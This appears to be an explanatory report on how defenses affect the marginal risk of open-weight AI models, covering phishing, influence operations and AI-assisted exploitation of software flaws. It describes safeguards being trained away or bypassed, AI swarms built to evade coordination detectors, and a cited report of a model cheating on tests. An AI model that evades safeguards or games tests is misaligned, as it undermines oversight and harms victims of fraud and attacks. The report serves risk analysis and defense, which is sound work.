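# How the ease of defense changes the marginal risk of open AI models

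## Why does marginal risk depend on defense?

The marginal risk of an openly released AI model is the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search or older software. Developers, researchers and government advisers use it to judge whether a release is acceptable. Marginal risk depends on both what the model can do and the defenses that protect potential victims, such as spam filters, software updates and content moderation. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little harm if mail providers stop nearly all scam emails, whoever wrote them, but much more if they do not. Estimating marginal risk therefore requires estimating the ease of defense, meaning how quickly, cheaply and completely people can build or strengthen protections against the added harm.

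### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight models. It places Claude 4 and GPT-5 on the closed side, although OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further for their own needs). Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers do not publish the training data and code.

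A developer who controls access can watch for abuse, close accounts, repair a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a harmful model, which deters casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep using and sharing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked to the public in March 2023, soon after Meta offered them to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license.

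Built-in safeguards are not reliable after release either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals away. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of harmful examples is enough. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found signs that it resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST added that people who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

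A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo a release. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It did so because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights are out, a developer who learns of an unforeseen misuse can do little about it. Defending against the misuse then falls to the people who run mail systems, maintain software or moderate platforms, and how much they can do depends on the threat as much as on the model.

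### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some past year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For example, an open model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia, but it appears to add some when compared with a closed model that refuses the question. The closed model also carries some risk, because users sometimes break its safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer.

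Analysts should state the added risk in absolute terms, as extra deaths or extra dollars lost, because percentages alone can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A moving baseline can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk of some harm by 10% over the release before, the risk after the tenth is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Only the post-AI baseline hides this kind of growth. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks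 in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, which is a post-AI baseline.

That practice has some justification, because if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, a company's own stricter protections may do little to make the world safer. But open releases make the practice more dangerous, since an open model stays in the baseline permanently. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying new open releases by comparison with earlier ones. Older industries avoid the problem by setting fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, regardless of how risky other plants are.

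The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise called for setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing models. It also noted, in the same passage, that stronger defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models become more useful to wrongdoers.

### Existing defenses and the ease of new ones

Kapoor and colleagues turned marginal risk into a procedure of six steps, which they adapted from threat modeling in computer security:

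1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, again without open models.
4. Collect evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against that new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Defense appears twice in this list, and each entry requires a different kind of evidence. For existing defenses, an analyst can examine which filters, laws and procedures operate on the day of release and how often they succeed. Email filters, for example, catch spear phishing (scam messages tailored to a particular recipient) whether a person or a model wrote the text. If such filters already stop most of what a new model would produce, the model adds little risk.

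Ease of defense is a forecast about protections that nobody has built yet, or that people could strengthen once the threat grows. It covers how long the work would take, what it would cost, and how much of the added harm would remain afterward. AI may itself help with defense. Kapoor and colleagues mention better detectors of disinformation and better fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software unexpected inputs.

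How well people defend against a threat now can differ from how easily they could strengthen that defense. Police already investigate child sexual abuse material, but this work is hard to scale up, and a large increase in AI-generated images may exceed their resources. A company whose employees log in with only a password is poorly defended against stolen passwords, but it could fairly quickly add a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, which is an established remedy. An analyst who looked only at present defenses would underrate the danger from AI-generated abuse images and overrate the danger from stolen passwords.

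Earlier research often skipped this part of the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. Musser's 2023 analysis of disinformation compared the cost of evading monitoring on closed and open models, but left out what social media platforms could do, such as moderating accounts by their behavior. Gopal and colleagues, also writing in 2023, proposed legal liability and insurance to address biological weapons risk, without evidence that either would work. Taken alone, these studies do not show that open models increase the risk, though the gaps do not make the studies wrong or show that the risk is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

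Kapoor and colleagues worked through two threats in full and reached opposite verdicts:

- **Automated vulnerability detection.** They judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automated tools to find software flaws for years, the team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same tools to find and fix flaws first. The verdict assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.
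- **Non-consensual intimate imagery.** They judged the marginal risk considerable and the defenses hard. Open image models let people without special skills produce sexual images of a specific person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Large platforms can remove the images, but encrypted or anonymous channels remain.

The first verdict is about the models of early 2024. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in AI cyber capability it had ever observed, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It now regards the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. A verdict of low marginal risk can therefore become outdated if the models' capabilities or the defenses against them change.

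The procedure's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of an open release against the risk and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula shows where defense enters the calculation:

expected harm = attempts × chance an attempt would work undefended × share that gets past defenses × damage per success

The formula above is a simpler version of the method Murray, Barrett and colleagues use in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI raises them. The formula above merges attackers and attempts into a single number and splits the probability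 of success in two to show the contribution of defense.

Suppose criminals send 1,000,000 scam emails and filters block 99% of them, so 10,000 arrive. If one in a thousand recipients falls for a message that arrives, and each victim loses $2,000, there are 10 victims and $20,000 in losses. An open model then makes the messages cheaper to write, and criminals send three times as many.

| Situation | Messages sent | Share blocked | Messages that arrive | Losses |
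|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Triple volume, same filters | 3,000,000 | 99% | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| Triple volume, better filters | 3,000,000 | 99.67% | about 10,000 | about $20,000 |

Without filters, the extra volume would put 2,000,000 more messages in front of recipients. Existing filters cut that to 20,000, and an analysis of existing defenses accounts for this reduction. Whether the remaining 20,000 get through depends on the ease of defense. If mail providers can raise the blocking rate from 99% to 99.67%, the marginal harm falls to zero, even though the model is as capable as before.

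Raising the block rate from 99% to 99.67% cuts the share of messages that get through by two-thirds, from one in 100 to one in 300. In general, if attempts grow by some factor, the share that gets through must shrink by the same factor to keep the harm constant. If the model also made messages persuasive enough to double the chance that a recipient falls for one, the filters would have to block 99.83%.

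Tests of a model's capabilities mainly help estimate the second term of the formula, the chance of success without defenses. Murray and colleagues make a related point when they criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds on capabilities, which are only a source of risk, rather than on the risk itself.

The formula leaves out how attackers react to defenses. Senders who face a better filter may send more messages or move from email to text messages, so the number of attempts depends on the defense. An estimate that changes one term and holds the others fixed will tend to overstate how much a defense helps.

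For some threats, such as attacks with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, one success can cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each would have a 10% chance of success without defenses, and defenses stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chance of at least one success is then about 1% a year. If the number of attempts triples, that chance rises to about 3% a year. Over twenty years, the tripling raises the chance of a catastrophe from about 18% to about 45%.

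The defense must improve by the same amount as before, since stopping 99.67% of attempts would bring the yearly chance of disaster back to about 1%. But here a single attempt that gets through is a disaster, while a mail system can let 10,000 scam messages through and still serve its users well.

Defenders also learn far less from experience when attacks are rare. Mail providers see thousands of failures and can adjust their filters, but nobody may know whether the defenses against a rare attack stop 99% of attempts or only 90%. At 90%, the yearly chance of catastrophe in this example would be close to 10%, yet there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of going a decade without one. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose because there are so few attempts to observe.

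### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Filters are one form of societal adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given AI capability, without restricting the capability. The paper describes a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and the use causes an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Refusal training and access controls act on the first two links. Those controls largely stop working once the weights are public, so adaptation has to act on the rest of the chain.

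Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing messages, breaks into the systems of an arms manufacturer and sells what is there to a foreign state. Adaptation can take the form of:

- **Avoidance**, which makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- **Defense**, which accepts that the use occurs and reduces the chance that it succeeds. The company can install tools that warn staff of suspicious messages.
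- **Remedy**, which accepts the initial harm and limits what follows. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are less useful to the buyer.

In the formula, avoidance mainly lowers the number of attempts, defense lowers the share of attempts that succeed, and remedy lowers the damage per success. Criminal penalties belong under avoidance, even though courts impose them after the crime, because they work by deterring people. The distinction matters most when one term is hard to change. Defenders who cannot lower the share of attacks that succeed may still be able to discourage attempts or limit the damage.

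Tse and colleagues build this dependence into their threshold for release. The danger a release creates depends on the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they could use it, while the amount of danger that is tolerable depends on society's resilience. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the scheme and has an interest in a rule that tolerates more danger when society is more resilient. However, the scheme also sets a lower capability limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot control open-weight models after release.

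How much credit resilience deserves depends on how well it works, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on that for most resilience measures against harms from AI. How quickly societies will respond is also uncertain. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

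## Can spam, fraud and influence operations be stopped without detecting AI text?

Most defenses against spam and online fraud work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, because they act on the computer that sent it, the account behind it, the link inside it or the payment that follows. An open model that writes better scams therefore does not by itself weaken these content-agnostic defenses. They work less well when criminals tailor a message to one person, phone instead of writing, or use AI to run many social media accounts that behave like unrelated people.

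### From the first email to the cash-out

Suppose a criminal sends emails that appear to come from a bank. Each email links to a copy of the bank's login page, which records whatever the victim types. The criminal uses the stolen password to log in to the real bank, transfers the victim's money to another account and withdraws it.

Before delivering an email that claims to come from a bank, the receiving mail server checks whether the bank's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) has authorized the sending computer, and whether the message carries a valid digital signature from that domain. A forged address fails these checks, however well the email is written. A criminal can get around them by registering a similar-looking domain and authenticating it properly, so mail providers also score domains and internet addresses by their past behavior. A new domain has no good record,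 and rate limits cap how many messages it can deliver. A criminal who uses an ordinary webmail or messaging service needs accounts, and the service can require a working phone number for each one.

If the email arrives, the mail program or browser can compare its link with lists of known phishing sites. If the victim types a password anyway, the bank can refuse a login from an unfamiliar device. Some services use passkeys, credentials that the user's device releases only to the genuine website, so a fake page can't collect them.

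Financial fraud still requires a transfer of money, which banks can delay or block. The victim's bank can delay a first payment to a new recipient, which gives the victim time to notice the fraud. The receiving bank can verify the identity of people who open accounts and freeze an account that collects money from several strangers and passes it on within minutes. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds insurance or compensation for victims, which limits the damage after the theft.

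None of these checks depends on the wording of the email. But better wording may persuade more people to click or to ignore a warning, which leaves more attempts for the later checks to stop.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use phishing to argue that the main defenses against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the criminal plan exists only in the attacker's code. If they are right, removing an open model's refusal training makes little difference to phishing, since refusals gave little protection to begin with. Kapoor and colleagues had already criticized Hazell's 2023 study of AI spear phishing for not examining whether criminals could use open models to get past the protections in mail services and operating systems.

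### Why detecting AI text is the weaker route

A filter that instead tried to recognize and block AI-written text would work poorly. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam in the data they analyzed by April 2025, according to Columbia Engineering. Their estimate for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, was only about 14%. On these deliberately cautious estimates, a perfect detector of AI text would have missed about half of the spam and 86% of the business email compromise. It would also have blocked honest mail that people had drafted with AI.

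Wei Hao, the study's lead author, found that attackers used AI mainly to correct their language and had not changed their strategies. The team also saw signs that attackers generate several versions of the same email. This makes filters that look for text already reported as spam less effective, but rewording an email does not change its link, its sending address or the bank account that receives the victim's money.

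Detectors of AI text can score well in laboratory tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one that identified 98.96% of AI-generated phishing emails. Detectors may do less well once attackers switch models or edit the output, and open weights give attackers more ways to do both. Developers of closed models can add a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to everything their model produces. But users of the open image model Stable Diffusion disabled its watermark, according to work by Thiel and colleagues (2023) cited by Kapoor and colleagues.

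A filter can also check a message for signs of fraud without determining whether AI wrote it. The 2026 paper trained a small model only on traditional phishing and harmless mail, then tested it on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. The model reached an F1 score of 91%, a measure that combines the share of phishing it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. AI-written phishing evidently shares many of the signs that give traditional phishing away, at least in a test of this size.

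General-purpose models can also detect phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, a test with only 18 legitimate emails cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would be too high for a mail service.

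### What spam earned before AI

Measurements from before the era of language models show which costs limited spammers. In the spring of 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam for its operators. They ran several of the relays that passed instructions to the infected machines, and they changed the links in the spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. For 26 days, they followed one campaign that advertised an online pharmacy.

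| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Roughly one email in 12 million led to an attempted purchase. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 for the whole campaign. Because the pharmacy campaign would have lost money at that price, the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running it themselves.

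Storm's operators spent almost nothing on writing, because Storm filled in templates and reused them for hundreds of millions of emails. A model that wrote the templates for free would have saved them very little. Even if better prose had tripled the orders, revenue would have been about $24 per million emails, well below the price of delivery. The researchers warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim can be profitable with far fewer successes.

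Much of the spam filtering in 2008 already worked without looking at what an email said. Of the infected machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single public blacklist of sending addresses. For machines that were added to the list only after receiving their instructions, the median delay was an hour and a half. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection.

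In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for where the spam business was easiest to interrupt. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the companies that hosted the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, software and imitation luxury goods. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

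Spammers could quickly and cheaply replace most of what they used. Many domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk, and a thousand hacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Banks were much harder to replace. Few would knowingly take such business, and opening a merchant account took days or weeks even through an intermediary. One participant in the trade later complained that Visa was burning them "with napalm" and that some programs were lucky to get half their payments through.

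This weak point exists only where criminals need to accept card payments. A fraudster who persuades a victim to pay by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant account, so defenders have to find a different weak point, such as the accounts that receive the transfers.

### Personalized phishing

Reputation systems depend on volume, since a sender's score falls as thousands of recipients report the same message. An email written for one person leaves much less evidence. The need to research each target by hand used to keep such attacks rare, and AI removes that limit.

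Heiding and colleagues tested how well AI does this work. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For about half of them, an AI tool searched the web for the person's projects, interests and colleagues and wrote an email from the resulting profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Of the people who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked a link, the same rate as for an email written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person could intervene in the AI's work and 12% for ordinary scam email.

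Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% is about 20 percentage points either way. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails. The result is therefore better evidence of what a convincing email costs than of whether AI or people write better.

The experiment did not measure how many such emails a good filter would stop. The ordinary scam email began as real spam, which many mail programs blocked, and the team reworked it until every program they tested accepted it. In the formula for expected harm, the click rates help estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed without defenses. They also count only clicks, which happen before a login check or a payment delay could prevent harm.

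A larger experiment, with 7,700 participants, separated the effect of personalization from that of authorship. Emails that a model had personalized using web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether people or models had written the generic ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) is consistent with this. Its participants rated 35 AI-written emails and were less suspicious of those that were more personal (correlation of −0.49) or whose senders seemed more credible (−0.44).

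Teaching people to spot bad grammar will therefore not help much, and other training may not either. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* reports an experiment in which nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details to AI-written emails. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible, even after awareness training. Controls that do not rely on the victim's judgment, such as passkeys, look more promising. Bernardi and colleagues suggest one that lets only a few employees open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

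Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers target large groups. They concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders, a gloomier view than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They give strong evidence that phishing attempts are getting cheaper, but they do not show that login and payment controls would fail against more of them.

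The study also gives little reason to single out open models. The team generated the emails with closed models and bypassed their safeguards with simple changes to the prompts. The models never refused to research a target. Compared with the closed models of 2024, an open model would have added little to this attack beyond freedom from monitoring and the option of further training on successful emails, which the team did not try.

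### Cloned voices and encrypted messages

A phone call avoids mail filters, and a cloned voice imitates something people use to recognize each other. Asaf Cidon, who supervised Hao's work at Columbia, said nobody should be concerned about AI-generated spam for now, provided it stays text-based, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

It is much less clear how well defenses work for cloned voices than for email. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed a 2019 analysis of voice cloning by Ovadya and Whittlestone, which described safeguards at two companies that made synthetic media but included little about whether they worked. Such safeguards would in any case not restrict someone who runs an open voice model at home.

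The remaining defenses work without analyzing the audio. Phone companies can verify the calling number, and a worried parent can hang up and call the child back on a known number. A bank can hold a large payment to a new recipient until the next day, which works against a caller who depends on panic. The hold works less well if the caller stays on the line and coaches the victim through the bank's questions.

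The operator of an encrypted messaging service cannot read the messages, so it cannot scan them on its servers for AI text or signs of fraud. It can still see how old an account is, how many strangers it contacts and how often they block or report it. A patient fraudster who spends weeks talking to a few victims from an established account would show few of these warning signs. Criminals already use channels other than email. *ALHD* (2025) reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a 22% increase in phishing by text message in the third quarter of 2024.

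### Influence operations need an audience

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Language models make its content cheaper to write, but the operator must also get people to see it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that distributing the content, which includes maintaining believable profiles and avoiding moderators, probably costs far more than writing it.

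Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so it did not necessarily fail even if it changed no votes.

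Platforms can make it harder to reach an audience by acting against fake accounts. In the early 2010s, researchers spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, and built software that recognized accounts registered from the same template. It caught 95% of them, and only about 6 in every 100,000 accounts it flagged were genuine. After Twitter acted on the results, 90% of the new fake accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, only 50% were, because the merchants had begun to adapt.

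Once accounts are active, platforms look for coordination. Their software compares what accounts share, when they post and whom they promote, and flags groups whose members are too similar to be acting independently. Suppose 10,000 links circulate in a day and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. On average they would have 0.04 links in common, so ten shared links would be very strong evidence of a connection. But real people do not choose links at random, and fans of the same team may well share the same ten. The platform therefore has to compare a suspicious group with genuine communities, and reviewers have to check the results.

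This method doesn't require judging whether a post is true or who wrote it. It also depends less on language than content filters do, though reviewers still need to understand what they are reading. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses Mali and Ethiopia as cases to examine how a shortage of training data in African languages may limit defenses there.

### Fleets of AI accounts

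Coordinated accounts are easy to detect when they copy each other. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI accounts that coordinate without copying. They describe a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of agents, and each could post on its own schedule, use local slang and spend months becoming part of a community before promoting anything.

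Such accounts would undermine coordination detectors, which assume that accounts under one operator behave alike. To have any effect, the swarm must still push a common message at some point, and that leaves a pattern. However, genuine protest movements leave a similar pattern, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train their swarms to imitate these movements. A platform that lowers its detection threshold to catch the swarm will therefore silence more real people.

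The paper is largely a forecast, and its claims about harm to democracy are conditional. A swarm's ability to vary its posts does not show that it can win an audience. Some of the behavior the paper describes has begun, though not on social media. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Account checks on social platforms cannot stop this, but AI developers could exclude sites with many duplicates and hardly any readers from their training data, again without detecting AI text.

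Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defense to stop swarms completely, so they aim to make them more expensive and easier to expose. They propose constant monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits, and testing detectors on simulated swarms before real swarms appear. They also want stronger proof that a person stands behind an account, which would raise an operator's costs whatever the accounts wrote. But millions of people lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely.

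Platforms may also choose not to use the defenses they have. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money, so Schroeder and colleagues favor mandatory rules, with penalties such as removal from app stores. They recognize that a government could abuse such rules to target platforms it dislikes.

Losing developer monitoring matters more for an influence operation than for a single scam email. The developer of a closed model could see all of an operator's personas together, while each platform sees only its own part of the operation.

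### Fraud losses and AI's share of them

Americans lost more than $12.5 billion to cybercrime in 2023, according to FBI figures that *ALHD* cites. The total covers many kinds of crime and does not separate out losses involving AI, or open models in particular. Victims usually don't know how the criminal wrote the message.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 gave criminals easy access to a capable chatbot. The finding that AI writes half of all spam does not help much either, because an email that a filter blocks does not harm its target, and a criminal who used AI might have succeeded without it.

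To attribute losses to open models, investigators would have to establish which model a criminal used and whether the fraud would have failed with a closed model or no model at all. The logs of a closed model's developer may help identify the model, but the developer of an open model has no logs of private use.

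## Can software be patched before openly available models exploit it?

When Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk to software, they assumed that defenders would find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. AI has since made flaws much quicker to find, and well-staffed projects such as the Firefox browser now fix them in large numbers. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and in autumn 2026 an open-weight model turned newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days. Software that updates itself every week comes closest to being patched in time, while hospital equipment, industrial controllers and abandoned programs are much further behind.

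### From discovery to installation

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. Defenders must complete six stages before a flaw stops being dangerous, and AI speeds up the early stages most.

| Stage | What happens | How much AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
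| Discovery | Someone suspects a flaw | Greatly, since models can search thousands of files in parallel |
| Validation | Someone reproduces the problem and discards false alarms and duplicates | Partly, since models can write test cases, but people still check many results |
| Fix | A programmer changes the code and checks that nothing else breaks | Partly, since models can draft the change, but people review it |
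| Publication | The changed code or a warning becomes public | Little, since people decide the timing |
| Release | The developer ships a new version | Somewhat, through automated testing and packaging |
| Installation | Users or administrators put the new version on their machines | Little, if the machine needs approval, downtime or a visit |

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. It can be long in open-source projects because anyone can read a code change before the version containing it is released. A company that keeps its code private usually makes a fix public only when it releases the update, so its patch gap is mainly the time users take to install it.

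An attacker who has found a flaw and built an exploit can skip most of these stages, such as reviewing a patch, testing it on other people's computers and persuading a hospital to restart its servers.

### The cost of a fix

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, provide a way to see where the work accumulates. They divide the cost of an AI bug hunt into five parts:

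C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

- C_G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, mostly payments for running the model.
- C_V is the cost of validating the reports.
- C_I is the cost of establishing what an attacker could do with a flaw, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first.
- C_R is the cost of preparing a remedy, including the patch and its tests.
- C_T is the cost to the software's maintainers of ranking, reviewing and shipping the remedy.

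Many reports turn out to be wrong. If a hunt produces N reports and a share p of them describe genuine flaws, the cost of each accepted fix is:

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × p)

Suppose a model produces 100 reports of software flaws for $10,000, 20 of them are genuine, and skilled labor costs $150 an hour. Checking each report takes one hour, or $15,000 in total. Each genuine flaw then takes eight hours to fix ($24,000 for all 20) and six hours for review and release ($18,000). The total cost is $67,000, or $3,350 per fix.

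If the model becomes ten times cheaper to run, the cost per fix falls only to $2,900, because people's time accounts for most of it. The team could instead spend the same $10,000 on ten times as many reports. If a fifth of those were also genuine, they would require 3,800 hours of work, about two years for one full-time employee. Cheaper discovery would then leave many known flaws unrepaired.

A real search for vulnerabilities in Firefox produced a similar share of genuine flaws. Over two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 as high severity. Its reviewers read about five reports for every genuine flaw. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validating a batch of this size would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, depending on the hours and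 wages assumed. Neither company has published its actual costs.

Maintainers can check a bug report faster when it includes a test that reliably triggers the problem than when it offers only plausible reasoning. Until recently, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, open-source projects knew AI-generated reports mainly as "unwanted slop", which took almost no effort to produce but a good deal to disprove. Volunteer maintainers have to do that work in their free time.

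### Firefox in spring 2026

A well-organized team can now fix hundreds of security flaws in a month. Mozilla reported fixing 423 in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). An AI system built around Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that a user might be attacked just by visiting a malicious page.

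Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla connected the model to existing bug-hunting software, ran many searches in parallel on temporary machines, removed duplicates and fed the results into its normal process for assigning, testing and releasing fixes. A project without these tools and processes could buy access to the same model and still fix far fewer flaws.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His conclusion depends on flaws becoming scarce, so that each round of repairs leaves attackers with fewer to find. The number of repairs does not measure how many flaws remain. Attackers might also never have found or been able to use some of the repaired flaws, so a twentyfold rise in fixes does not mean Firefox is twenty times safer.

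Each patch also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. When Mozilla changes a few lines of public code, someone who compares the old and new versions may be able to work out what was wrong and attack users who haven't yet received the update. A project that fixes hundreds of flaws a month publishes hundreds of these clues. Using them to build an attack used to take considerable time and skill.

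### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On September 17, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders under Project Glasswing.

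Anthropic's researchers also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. But its finding is consistent with a test by the security company Irregular, which gave the released model 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

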